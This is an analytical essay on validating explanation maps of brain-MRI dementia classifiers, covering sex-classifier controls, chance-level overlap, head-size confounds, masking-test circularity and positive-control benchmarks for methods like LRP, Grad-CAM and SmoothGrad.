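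Leonardsen and colleagues searched a database for studies of Alzheimer's disease, Lewy body dementia, frontotemporal dementia and dementia in general. They found 394 experiments from 124 articles, with 3,972 coordinates, and used the 3,692 that lay inside the template brain. These studies cover a broader mix of diseases than the team's own patients had, which limits how closely even a perfect Alzheimer's map could match the reference.

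Wang and colleagues had used a narrower reference, drawn from 77 experiments on Alzheimer's disease. They excluded experiments that used data from ADNI, the North American study that supplied their own 502 scans. Leonardsen and colleagues list no such exclusion in their search terms, although many of their patients came from ADNI, so some of the same people may have contributed to both the reference and the results compared with it.

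The earlier study, by Wang and colleagues, used the weights of a support vector machine, a simpler classifier trained on the same diagnoses, as its baseline. Maps from three explanation methods, including LRP, all matched the reference better than these weights did. This result helps in choosing between ways of mapping Alzheimer's disease, but it cannot show how much of the match would remain without training on the diagnoses, because both classifiers learned from them. The later study's important addition was a classifier trained on sex instead.

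### The dementia map's lead

The table shows the correlation of each average map with the reference map, together with the results of the masking test.

| Source of the map | Correlation with the reference map | AOPC in the masking test |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia classifier | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex classifier | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Untrained network | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Dementia classifier with scrambled images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

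The dementia map's correlation is 0.23 higher than the sex map's, which is 0.41. The article reports both correlations without estimates of their uncertainty, and the 0.41 comes from a single sex classifier. Training several would show how much that figure varies by chance.

Leonardsen and colleagues also calculated the Dice overlap between the explanation map and the reference map at many percentile cut-offs, keeping only the voxels above the cut-off in each map. As they raised the cut-off, the overlap fell steadily for all three baselines but levelled off for the dementia map.

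They then averaged the scores within each brain region and found that the dementia map and the reference map generally agreed. The same three regions, including the amygdala, ranked highest in both. The published comparison does not include the sex map, so readers cannot tell whether agreement on these regions is unusual.

### How much overlap arises by chance

The falling curves of the baselines are easier to interpret after working out what chance alone would produce. Take an image of $N$ voxels and two unrelated regions that each fill a fraction $f$ of it. A voxel lies in both regions with probability $f^2$, so they share $f^2N$ voxels on average. The expected Dice overlap is therefore about

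$$\frac{2f^2N}{fN + fN} = f$$

Now suppose both regions must lie inside the brain, which fills a fraction $b$ of the image. A brain voxel belongs to each region with probability $f/b$. The brain contains $bN$ voxels, so the regions share $bN(f/b)^2 = f^2N/b$ voxels, and the expected overlap rises to $f/b$. If the brain fills a quarter of the image and each region fills 5%, chance overlap is 0.20 instead of 0.05.

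The regions may also differ in size. According to Wang and colleagues, GingerALE, the program that both studies used for the meta-analysis, sets the reference map to zero wherever the result was not significant. A low cut-off therefore cannot make the reference region larger than its significant clusters. If the explanation map keeps a fraction $f$ and the reference map a fraction $g$, the expected overlap is

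$$\frac{2fg}{b(f+g)}$$

The next table applies this formula to a brain that fills a quarter of the image and a reference map whose clusters fill a fifth of the brain. These proportions are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Image kept in the explanation map | Image kept in the reference map | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the whole brain) | 5% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.04 |

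Chance overlap falls as the regions shrink, so a map with no disease information should produce a falling curve. This explains most of the fall in the three baselines. The dementia map's level curve is more informative. With the proportions in the table, a constant overlap of 0.30 would be one and a half times the chance level when both maps keep 5% of the image, and more than seven times when they keep 1%. Agreement would then be furthest above chance among the voxels with the highest scores, which are also the ones a doctor would notice first.

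The chance values in the table are averages. A single map may score well above or below them because explanation maps consist of smooth patches, and a few large ones can fall on or beside the disease regions by luck. The printed formula is missing a factor of 2, which may also have halved the published curves. If it did, the chance values need halving too.

### What the outline of the brain adds

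The map from an untrained network correlated with the reference map at 0.40, even though the network had not been trained to detect dementia. Anatomy may explain this, since many disease regions are near bright tissue and sharp boundaries. Both maps are also zero outside the brain, and if the researchers included those voxels in the calculation, the agreement there may have raised the correlation.

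The size of this effect follows from the formula for a correlation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation among brain voxels only, and let $c_r$ and $c_g$ be the standard deviations of the two maps inside the brain, each divided by that map's mean. The correlation over the whole image is

$$\text{nCC} = \frac{\rho\, c_r c_g + 1 - b}{\sqrt{(c_r^2 + 1 - b)(c_g^2 + 1 - b)}}$$

For the six-voxel example in the first section, where half of the voxels were empty, this gives the same 0.875 as the direct calculation.

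A map that gives every brain voxel the same score contains only the outline of the brain. If the brain fills a quarter of the image, this map has a correlation of 0.40 with a reference map that is 1 in a fifth of the brain and 0 elsewhere. The match with the untrained network's result is a coincidence of the chosen proportions, but the example shows that the outline alone can produce a correlation of that size.

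Two details suggest that the empty voxels did count. The printed formula sums over all positions in the image, not just those in the brain. The low score for scrambled images also fits. The researchers set relevance to zero wherever the scan was zero. If they applied that rule to the scrambled images, it removed almost nothing, because random noise is hardly ever exactly zero. Those maps would then fill the whole image and lack the brain's outline, which could account for much of the gap between 0.12 and 0.40. This remains an inference because the project's documentation covers how to install and run the models but not how the researchers scored the maps.

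Counting the empty voxels would not necessarily have favoured the dementia map. Suppose that $c_r$ is 1 for both classifiers' maps and the other proportions stay the same. The correlations of 0.64 and 0.41 would then correspond to about 0.55 and 0.22 inside the brain. The dementia map's lead would grow from 0.23 to 0.33, because the outline had raised the lower correlation more. If the two maps varied by different amounts inside the brain, the correction could instead shrink the lead. Repeating the calculation with brain voxels only would show whether the lead grows or shrinks.

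### Why did the sex classifier score no better than an untrained network?

The sex classifier's map scored only 0.01 higher than the untrained network's map. The simplest interpretation is that learning to recognise sex did not shift relevance towards the disease regions. If so, features that help with any task on brain scans explain little of the dementia map's higher score, which is the result Leonardsen and colleagues needed from this control.

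The sex classifier's map and the untrained network's map could have equal scores and still highlight different disease regions. Correlating the two maps directly would show how much training changed the map.

The outline of the brain could also hide a real difference between the sex classifier and the untrained network. A trained network usually concentrates relevance in some places, which makes its map less like a uniform brain shape. In the example above, a completely even map scores 0.40 with no correlation inside the brain, while a more uneven map with $c_r = 1$ needs a correlation of 0.22 inside the brain to reach 0.41. The sex classifier might therefore match the disease regions better, even though the two networks' overall scores are almost the same.

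The sex classifier may also have been a weak control. The researchers rotated and shifted the scans to fit the template but did not rescale them, so differences in head size remained. A network that can tell men from women by head size has less need for the detailed anatomy that a dementia classifier uses. High accuracy would not show whether the sex classifier relied on head size or on detailed anatomy.

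### Evidence for dementia, but evidence for only one sex

Removing negative relevance affects the two classifiers differently. All 697 patients had dementia, and the dementia classifier gave them all a positive score, so the positive part of each of its maps shows the evidence for the correct answer.

The sex classifier also has one output, so one sex must have positive scores and the other negative scores. If men have positive scores, positive relevance in a man's map is evidence that he is a man. In a woman's map, most of the evidence for the correct answer is then negative, and the researchers' procedure replaces it with zero, leaving only whatever made her scan look more like a man's.

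For example, a man might get a score of 4 and a woman a score of −4. Under the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the relevance in the man's map is all positive and adds up to 4, while the relevance in the woman's is all negative and adds up to −4. Removing the negative values therefore leaves her map empty. With a larger $\beta$, her map keeps some positive relevance, but it isn't the evidence for her sex.

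If Leonardsen and colleagues applied the same steps to both classifiers, as their description implies, the average sex map mainly shows the evidence for one sex and draws on only about half of the patients. This does not necessarily lower its correlation with the reference map, because correlation ignores a map's overall strength. But it does make the result depend on the arbitrary choice of which code each sex received. If the features typical of men lie closer to the disease regions than those typical of women, swapping the codes would make the control harder or easier to beat.

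The project's documentation does not resolve this either. It lists five dementia networks and three age networks, but no sex classifier and no coding of the sexes. The newer documentation, in *pyment-public* on Leonardsen's own account (estenhl), lists only three models from 2025. Anyone repeating the control would have to train the sex classifier again.

A simple remedy is to reverse the signs in the maps of everyone the classifier assigns to the sex coded as negative, before removing negative values. Every map then shows the evidence for the predicted sex. Another option is to make one map per class. *A novel classification framework for genome-wide association study of whole brain MRI* does this with a variant of Grad-CAM. It presents a map for each sex and the absolute difference between them, so neither sex drops out because of its coding.

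### The masking test and its circularity

Leonardsen and colleagues ran the masking test on scans of the same 697 patients. They used each of the four sets of maps to decide where to place the noise cubes, but the prediction always came from the dementia classifier.

The average prediction started at 0.89. If it had dropped to 0.50 in the first round and stayed there, the AOPC would have been 0.39. The dementia maps had an AOPC of 0.231, about 60% of that. The 20 cubes, each 15 voxels on a side, contain at most 67,500 voxels, or 1.2% of the image, so the dementia maps had identified small areas on which the prediction depended heavily. Cubes placed according to the sex maps hardly changed the prediction, with an AOPC of 0.009.

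The sex maps control for the effect of the noise. Scans masked using the sex maps had the same number and size of boxes, but the prediction barely changed. The steep fall with the dementia maps therefore depends on where the boxes were, which is good evidence that those maps are faithful to the dementia classifier.

The test is much weaker evidence about the disease. Leonardsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly circular. The regions that matter to a model are the ones that drive its predictions, so covering regions from the dementia classifier's own maps should affect its predictions more than covering regions from the sex classifier's maps. A dementia classifier that relied entirely on a shortcut could produce the same result, because covering the shortcut would lower its prediction and the sex classifier's maps would highlight other regions.

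The researchers reply that they alternated the models used for testing and validation, and that avoiding the circularity completely would require separate datasets and more and larger cohorts. Using patients whom a network has not seen prevents it from being tested on scans it has memorised, but a dementia classifier is still used to judge maps made to explain a dementia classifier. Separate datasets would help only if they did not share the same shortcut. A crossed test, in which both sets of maps are also used to mask scans for the sex classifier, would at least show whether each classifier depends on its own regions.

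The coding of the sexes also affects this test, because the test uses each patient's own map rather than the average. If a woman's sex map is mostly negative, its highest value marks the strongest evidence that she is a man, or just the place with the least evidence that she is a woman. So for about half of the patients, the cubes may have missed the regions that the sex classifier relied on most. This could explain some of the difference between 0.231 and 0.009.

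Another analysis in the same study avoids the circularity by comparing the maps with a later outcome. Leonardsen and colleagues followed 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, none of whom had been in the training data, and tried to predict who would have dementia within five years. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.515, close to guessing. Adding the dementia classifier's prediction raised it to 0.889, and adding 64 numbers that summarised each person's explanation map raised it to 0.903.

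So the maps seem to contain a little information about the future that the prediction alone does not. This analysis did not include the sex classifier, though it would have been a natural control. If 64 numbers from its maps had raised the AUC by the same amount, the gain would have come from a detailed description of the brain rather than an explanation of dementia.

### Other checks in later studies

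No later dementia study appears to have repeated the comparison with a sex classifier. Martin and colleagues instead looked for agreement across eleven explanation methods and two types of network. Their networks diagnosed Alzheimer's disease with a balanced accuracy of 81%, and the gradient-based methods agreed strongly on regions relevant to the disease. Comparing several methods and networks guards against the quirks of any one of them. But gradient-based methods share much of their calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

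*An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and Levin, 2025) combined explanation maps with measurements of brain anatomy, using a network trained on scans from six cohorts. Although such measurements can show whether a highlighted structure is unusual in the person being examined, they cannot show that the network highlighted it because of dementia, since a classifier trained for a different task may highlight the same structure.

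*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) still uses masking, applying it to gradient maps for several brain disorders and for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Covering the highest-scoring regions made the predictions for patients fall faster, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the model had extracted genuine signs of disease. Leonardsen and colleagues' objection to their own test applies here too. The paper has stronger support for tuberculosis, because the maps outlined infections that a clinical expert had marked on the X-rays.

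The closest later comparison is between sex and age, with no disease involved. *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (2025) used the same type of network as the dementia study to predict sex and age in four cohorts. For each task, it averaged the heatmaps of the five most confident predictions in each cohort. For both tasks, the heatmaps highlighted the brainstem, the cerebellum, deep brain structures, and parts of the limbic, insular, temporal and occipital regions.

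The paper describes these patterns as specific to each task but lists the same regions for both. The comparison is visual and uses only a few scans, and brains do change with age, so it does not measure how large the overlap would be for an irrelevant label. But dementia damages some of these regions. A researcher who saw only a dementia map from such a network could easily take them as a sign of the disease, although a network trained to predict sex highlights them too.

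## Is sex unrelated enough to dementia, and what other labels could serve?

The control works only if sex is unrelated to dementia, which can mean three things: the labels are independent, so that knowing a person's sex does not help to guess the diagnosis; sex and dementia involve separate brain regions; or the two classifiers use separate features of the scans. Matching patients and healthy controls by sex, as Leonardsen and colleagues did, makes the labels independent, but the regions or the features may still overlap.

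### Independent labels, shared features

Suppose a dataset has 100 people in each of four groups, with the following invented average hippocampal volumes in cubic centimetres.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Dementia | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.2 | |

Half of the men and half of the women have dementia, so the sex and dementia labels are independent. But the hippocampus is 0.8 cm³ smaller in people with dementia than in healthy people, and 0.4 cm³ smaller in women than in men. A classifier trained on either label can therefore use the size of the hippocampus, and its explanation map may highlight that region.

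A dementia classifier would be more accurate in this dataset if it also detected sex. A volume of 3.4 is below the midpoint for men (3.6) but above the midpoint for women (3.2), so it suggests dementia in a man and health in a woman. If volumes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, a single cut-off at 3.4 classifies 81% of people correctly, while separate cut-offs for men and women classify 84% correctly. A well-trained dementia classifier may therefore contain features that detect sex, although sex alone does not predict the diagnosis.

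Head size can play the same role even though it is not a sign of dementia. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, built a simple classifier for Alzheimer's disease from four numbers: age, intracranial volume (the space inside the skull), and the volumes of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. It outperformed their convolutional network. Intracranial volume helps such a classifier because a hippocampus of a given size is more worrying in a large head than in a small one. It is also one of the best predictors of sex, so measuring it may help both a dementia classifier and a sex classifier.

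If sex and disease are not independent in the training data, a disease classifier can use sex as a shortcut. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on scans chosen so that most patients were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, then tested them on scans with the opposite mix. These networks performed worse than networks whose training and test scans had similar mixes.

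To see whether sex features were responsible, Achara and colleagues ranked brain regions by their average Grad-CAM score in the biased disease network, an unbiased one and a sex classifier. They then calculated how far each region's rank in the biased network and in the sex classifier differed from its rank in the unbiased network. Across regions, the two sets of differences had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85, depending on the training set and the type of network.

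Much of that correlation could arise without any sex features, because both sets of differences subtract the same unbiased ranks. If all three rankings were noise with the same spread, the correlation would still be about 0.5. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to allow for this. The correlation passed the test with both types of network for one of the two sex-biased training sets, and with neither for the other. This is reasonable evidence that a disease classifier can come to use sex features, but it is weaker than the correlations suggest. A sex classifier would be a useful control for such a model, since similar maps would suggest that the disease classifier had partly learned to recognise sex.

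### Which regions do sex classifiers use?

At least one of the three regions that stood out in the dementia maps, the parahippocampal gyrus, is also informative about sex. *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* compared its sex classifier's scores with the volumes of 139 grey-matter regions. The strongest correlations, above 0.4, were with the lingual gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the front part of the right parahippocampal gyrus. Head size may explain part of these correlations, because most regions are larger in a larger head.

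Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?*, reviewed 35 studies of sex classification in more than 110,000 healthy people. Among them, Matte Bon and colleagues (2024) predicted sex with 82.3% accuracy from the volumes of limbic structures, which usually include the amygdala and the hippocampus, compared with 79.7% from the whole brain and 77.6% from non-limbic regions. Luo and colleagues (2019) found almost the opposite pattern, with frontal regions the most informative (87.87%) and the temporal gyrus the least (62.89%).

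These results suggest that many parts of the brain carry information about sex, so a network could reach high accuracy with or without using the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe that Alzheimer's disease damages early. One team's sex map is therefore a poor guide to where relevance will appear in the map from another team's sex classifier.

Temporal regions can help predict sex long before dementia is a possibility. In *Prediction of Gender from Longitudinal MRI data via Deep Learning*, Bi, Abrol and colleagues (2022) trained a network on grey-matter images of 9,220 children aged nine and ten. It reached a balanced accuracy of 97.3% on new children. When the researchers covered one brain region at a time, the prediction depended most on frontal gyri and the inferior temporal gyrus. They did not use LRP or gradients, so the result is not an artifact of those methods.

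*Precise diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease based on sex-specific gray matter characteristics* offers the most direct comparison of regions. It identifies 11 clusters of grey matter that differ between men and women, some of them in the limbic and temporal lobes. Eight of the 11 also shrink in women with Alzheimer's disease, and eight shrink in men with it. The overlap is large, but Alzheimer's disease shrinks grey matter in much of the brain, so we can't tell whether the overlap is unusual without knowing how many clusters without a sex difference also shrink.

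Dementia can also alter the sex differences. *Relationship of sex differences in cortical thickness and memory* reports that women's cortex stayed more stable than men's up to mild cognitive impairment, then thinned faster between that stage and Alzheimer's dementia. The faster thinning was in the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe), the temporal lobe and the cingulate gyrus, which the disease affects heavily. A sex classifier based on cortical thickness became less accurate as impairment progressed.

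This matters when a sex map is made only from patients' scans, as in the dementia study. A sex classifier may be more accurate in patients and healthy people together than in patients alone, so anyone using this control should report the accuracy for patients separately.

### How much of the work can head size do?

Male brains are 8 to 12% larger than female brains on average, according to Sapuan and colleagues. In *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI*, Ebel, Domin and colleagues (2023) classified people in a large population study as women if their intracranial volume was below about 1,530 ml, and as men otherwise. This rule was right for 82.2% of people, without using any information about structures inside the brain.

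Whether a network can use such a rule depends on how researchers align the scans. Rigid registration, which the dementia study used, only shifts and rotates the head (six degrees of freedom), so head size stays the same. Affine registration (twelve degrees of freedom) also allows stretching and shearing, so it can bring all heads to roughly the same size. Non-linear registration also warps individual structures to fit a template.

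A 10% difference in brain volume is easy to see at the edge of a rigidly registered scan. The larger brain is about 3% longer in each direction, because the cube root of 1.10 is 1.032. If the smaller brain is 160 mm long, the larger one is about 165 mm long and extends about 2.5 mm further at each end, which is two or three extra layers of brain tissue with 1 mm voxels.

The next table compares results with and without a correction for head size. The second row comes from *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*, which cites the result as one of several signs that uncorrected grey-matter measurements predict sex very accurately. The third and fourth rows come from Sapuan and colleagues.

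| Information used | Correction for head size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intracranial volume only (Ebel and colleagues) | None | 82.2% |
| Subcortical volumes and cortical thickness (Chekroud and colleagues) | None | 92% |
| Grey-matter volumes (Sanchis-Segura and colleagues, 2022) | None | 90.0% |
| Grey-matter voxels (Ebel and colleagues) | Normalised for volume | 95.78% |
| Children's grey matter (Bi and colleagues) | Fitted to a common template | 97.3% |

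The studies used different people and methods, so we cannot tell from the rows how much a correction lowers accuracy. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues examined this within one study and found that sex differences became much smaller after they controlled for intracranial volume. Fitting brains to a template may leave traces of their original size, because some versions of the procedure store the original volume as brightness. Ebel and colleagues worried that such traces might remain after they normalised their scans, so they also sorted people into 10 ml bins of intracranial volume and built matched groups of men and women.

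A classifier can evidently recognise sex without head size, but training may well favour such an easy clue when it is available. The dementia study's sex classifier was about 39 percentage points better than guessing. If head size was as informative there as in Ebel and colleagues' data, it could have accounted for about 32 of those points.

Head size also changes LRP scores. LRP divides the model's output among the voxels, so for the same output, each voxel in a larger brain receives less relevance on average, as Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*. A brain with 10% more voxels receives about 9% less relevance per voxel. Hofmann and colleagues therefore compared people by the total relevance in a region, not the average per voxel.

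In an average map of both sexes, women's scans therefore count slightly more than men's if their scores are equally strong. This should hardly affect the correlation with a reference map, but it would matter in a study comparing the brightness of men's and women's maps.

### When is the control too strict or too lenient?

Shared regions and head size bias the control in opposite directions. Let $D$ be the disease map's correlation with the reference map and $C$ the sex map's. The ideal control would have the score $G$, which reflects only the anatomy, the explanation method and generally useful features. Let $S$ be the amount that sex features inside disease regions add to the sex map's score, and $M$ the amount that is missing because the sex classifier has not learned the general features. Treating these amounts as if they simply add up, the measured lead is

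$$D - C = (D - G) - S + M$$

Suppose that $D$ is 0.60 and $G$ is 0.40, so the lead should be 0.20. If sex features in the amygdala and the temporal lobe add 0.15 to the control's score, the measured lead shrinks to 0.05, and a good dementia map seems unspecific. If the sex classifier instead relies on head size and its score falls by 0.15 because it lacks general features, the lead grows to 0.35, and an ordinary map seems impressive. If both effects occur, the errors happen to cancel and the measured lead is 0.20.

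The interpretation of a result depends on which error is more likely. If the control shares many regions with dementia, even a sound dementia map may fail to beat it, so beating it is good evidence that the map is specific. A control based on head size is easy to beat, so a clear lead over it is only weak evidence. The lack of a clear lead, however, is strong evidence that the dementia map is no more specific than a simple outline.

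The sex map in the dementia study scored about the same as the untrained network's map, so the more likely error is that head size made the control too lenient. This is not certain, because relevance at the brain's edge can also raise a score if the reference map includes much of the outer cortex, but the three highest-ranking regions in that study's reference map lie deeper.

### Dementia classifiers can work better for women

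A disease classifier can work better for one sex than the other even when it is trained on balanced data. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data from 432 people, 126 of them with Alzheimer's disease, with equal numbers of men and women of similar age. They selected and split the data ten times and trained five networks on each version.

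| Average over 50 networks | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 87.58% | 79.05% |
| Patients correctly identified | 83.77% | 71.10% |
| Healthy people correctly identified | 91.38% | 86.99% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

The women were not more severely ill than the men. Two of the three clinical scales showed no significant difference between the sexes, and the third showed slightly more severe disease in men in some versions of the data. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that men may tolerate more brain damage before they develop symptoms. Some healthy men would then have brains that look diseased, making them harder to distinguish from patients.

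Klingenberg and colleagues also made LRP maps, and the average maps for men and women showed no clear visual difference. The regions ranked in much the same order for both, with the entorhinal area, hippocampus and amygdala among the highest. But the density of relevance was consistently higher in women, and it varied 10 to 30% more between male patients than between female patients. Brain size is unlikely to explain the higher density, because all the brains had been warped to the same template. They attribute it to the classifier's greater confidence, because a higher output gives LRP more relevance to distribute.

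An average map can therefore hide a difference of more than eight percentage points in accuracy. The difference also affects which patients contribute to the map if, as in the dementia study, the map includes only those correctly identified. If that study's classifier had missed men and women at the rates in the table, the share of women would have risen from 47% among all patients to 51% among those in the average. This shift is small, but matching cannot prevent it because it arises after training.

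Petersen and colleagues varied the proportion of women in the training data from 0 to 100%. As the proportion rose, their network became more accurate for both sexes at predicting whether mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease or remain stable. The accuracy of the simple classifier based on four numbers hardly changed. The researchers suspect that women with the disease are more useful training examples because it develops differently in women and men. The mix of sexes seems to influence which disease features a network learns, so the disease classifier and its control should be trained on the same people.

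### What would make a better label?

A good control label has to be a real property that a classifier can learn from the scans, and recognizing it has to require the kind of anatomical features a disease classifier might use. It should be possible to balance the label against the diagnosis. Its features should be spread across the organ but have little known overlap with the disease regions. These two requirements for the features conflict, because features spread across the whole brain will fall inside some of the regions that dementia damages.

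A control label must be learnable from the scans, which rules out many labels that otherwise seem suitable. *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* reports an AUC of 1.00 for sex in people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. For major cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes, the AUC was only 0.57 for past events and 0.53 for future ones, too low for either label to serve as a control. The AUC for sex was lower in three outside datasets, at 0.85 to 0.91, so researchers still need to check accuracy on the scans they are studying.

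**Age** is a poor null label for dementia because ageing and dementia change many of the same regions, even though age is learnable, realistic and easy to balance, and its features extend across the brain. Hofmann and colleagues examined LRP maps from age-predicting networks in 1,855 people aged 18 to 82. Relevance correlated most strongly with ventricle volume (0.69), and was also related to the thickness and volume of the temporal and parietal cortex. In the UK Biobank, predicted age correlated with the volume of the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, one of the top regions in the dementia maps.

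Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* that a network meant to diagnose a neurodegenerative disease may rely on age because the disease can resemble accelerated ageing. An age classifier is useful for studying that problem. A dementia map that clearly outperforms an age map probably contains more than signs of ageing, but failing to do so would not show that the dementia map is wrong.

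**Scanner or site** has no biological connection with dementia, and researchers can balance it by matching, as in the dementia study. Sapuan and colleagues caution that networks can learn traces of a scanner's magnetic gradients or head coil arrangement. A site classifier might need only these traces and no anatomy. Its map would then be too easy for a dementia map to outperform, although it could help locate technical differences between sites.

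**Handedness** has little known connection with dementia, but researchers would first have to show that a network can learn it from an ordinary structural scan. About nine in ten people are right-handed, so a network could reach 90% accuracy by labeling everyone right-handed, without learning anything from the scans. Balanced accuracy would reveal this, but the network would still have few left-handed people to learn from. Achara and colleagues faced a similar shortage when they trained networks to distinguish Black from White participants. Only 85 of the 743 people in one dataset were Black. The networks' F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black participants.

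For other organs, whether sex is a suitable label depends on where the images of men and women differ. Petersen and colleagues cite studies in which networks identified sex, age and ethnicity from chest X-rays. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, so a sex classifier may highlight the same area as a classifier for pneumonia in the lower lobes, which would make the control too strict. For tuberculosis, which often affects the top of the lungs, the same sex map could be too lenient a control.

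Networks can also learn to recognise sex in photographs of the retina, although eye doctors ordinarily cannot. Doctors' knowledge is therefore little help in predicting whether the features networks use to recognise sex overlap with those of an eye disease. Researchers would have to measure the overlap for each disease.

A label can be a poor control even if a classifier predicts it perfectly. In *Interpretable predictions from whole-body FDG-PET/CT using parameters associated with clinical outcome*, Tarai, Lundström and colleagues (2026) trained networks on about 1,000 PET/CT examinations, which combine a map of sugar uptake with an X-ray scan of the anatomy. The AUC was 1.00 for sex and 0.95 for distinguishing people with cancer from those without. Grad-CAM maps for sex mainly highlighted the genitals and chest, while those for cancer mainly highlighted tumours. For tumours elsewhere in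 the body, a cancer map would easily match the tumour better than a sex map, even if the cancer classifier had learned little that was specific to cancer. For lung tumours, the control could be too strict because the sex map also highlights the chest.

Age may be the better label for these scans, although it is a poor one for dementia. The age maps of Tarai and colleagues highlighted the liver, the thigh and shoulder muscles, and areas around the hips and pelvis, so the network used anatomy from much of the body. Age would have to be balanced across diagnoses, because cancer becomes more common with age. Tumours can also interfere with the control. Some of the largest errors in predicted age occurred in patients whose cancer had spread throughout the body.

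## Could the explanation method itself produce the result?

Leonardsen and colleagues used LRP for both the dementia maps and the sex maps. If LRP highlights the borders of the ventricles regardless of what a network has learned, both sets of maps will match the reference map partly for that reason. Comparing the two sets cancels much of this error, but it cannot show whether LRP would have found the dementia signal. Testing that requires a positive control, a task whose signal lies in one place that the researchers know in advance.

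### Tasks with a known answer

The most extensive positive controls for brain scans come from *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, an August 2025 preprint based on about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank. The researchers constructed labels whose signal lay in a chosen region, without altering the scans.

Ordinary measurements do not work as labels of this kind. A network trained to predict hippocampal volume can estimate it from the ventricles, because both structures change with age and head size. If the map then highlights the ventricles, researchers cannot tell whether the network used them or the explanation method made a mistake.

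The researchers therefore removed from each measurement whatever they could predict from the rest of the brain. For the left hippocampus, they took 99 measurements of deep brain structures, excluded every measurement of the hippocampus, and reduced the others to components, which are patterns in which many measurements vary together. They then used linear regression to predict the hippocampal volume from these components, and took the part they could not predict as the new label. This correction raised the share of voxels significantly correlated with the label that lay in or near the hippocampus from 11% to 90%.

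As a check, the researchers blanked out the target region, trained new networks on the altered scans, and measured R², the share of the variation in the label that a network predicts. R² fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus and from 0.74 to zero for the pallidum, another deep structure, but was still 0.31 for the brain stem. The preprint gives the extra margin around each blanked region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the blanked area around the hippocampus took in much of the temporal lobe, so the check would locate the signal only roughly.

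Real diseases affect several places at once, so the researchers also invented two "artificial diseases". In one, people counted as patients if they had a thick postcentral gyrus (a fold near the top of the brain) and a small hippocampus, after both measurements were corrected. The networks classified 83% of people correctly for one disease and 80% for the other, which is only about 8 and 5 percentage points better than calling everyone healthy.

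A more clinical task was to predict the total volume of a person's white matter lesions, bright spots that become more common with age and are associated with stroke and dementia. The known answer was an automatic outline of each person's lesions.

### Where the maps pointed

The preprint scores maps in three ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that falls inside the target region, counting negative relevance as positive:

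$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\text{relevance inside the target region}}{\text{total relevance}}$$

The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the target is among the three highest-ranked brain regions. A random ranking of the 101 regions would place the target in the top three about 3% of the time.

The false positive rate is the share of cases with high relevance more than 2 cm from the target, where "high" means above the 99th percentile of the relevance within 2 cm of the target. A single strong spot outside that area seems to be enough for a case to count as a false positive, so even maps of pure noise would have a rate close to 100%.

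The table gives the rates for eight of the corrected labels. The LRP column shows the lowest and highest rates among four versions with different rules.

| Label | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 11–45% | 1% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 26–48% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 29–59% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
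| Hippocampus, volume | 41–72% | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 86–99% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 63–86% | 22% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 23–35% | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 8–22% | 2% | 61% | 99% |

The LRP maps often spread over both sides of the brain, even when the signal came from one small structure. A doctor could easily mistake this pattern for a sign of a disease that affects many regions.

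In the preprint's table, Grad-CAM found four of the eight targets in more than 60% of cases, although the preprint concludes that it consistently failed to find the target. It almost always missed the hippocampus, the structure that dementia researchers most want to see. Taking the map from an earlier layer with finer resolution raised the rate for the hippocampus to 65% but lowered the rate for the caudate from 84% to 8%.

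SmoothGrad also located the lesions best. Repeating the main analyses with a different network design, DenseNet-121, produced the same pattern of results.

They then applied the methods to 7,769 photographs in which the main object had been outlined, and the ranking reversed. LRP and Grad-CAM did well, while SmoothGrad did worse. Developers tuned many of these methods on photographs, where a good map traces the edges of an object. A method's success on photographs is evidently a poor guide to its performance on brain scans.

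### Are all the false positives mistakes?

In the preprint's main text, any relevance outside the target region counts as a failure of the explanation method. But according to the supplement, there may be a good reason for the network to use other parts of the image.

Suppose one person's hippocampus measures 4.0 cm³, compared with 3.7 predicted from the rest of the brain, and another person's measures 3.6, compared with a predicted 3.3. The corrected label is 0.3 for both. To get both right, a network has to use other parts of the brain to estimate how large the hippocampus should be. The ventricles are an obvious candidate because they enlarge as the brain shrinks.

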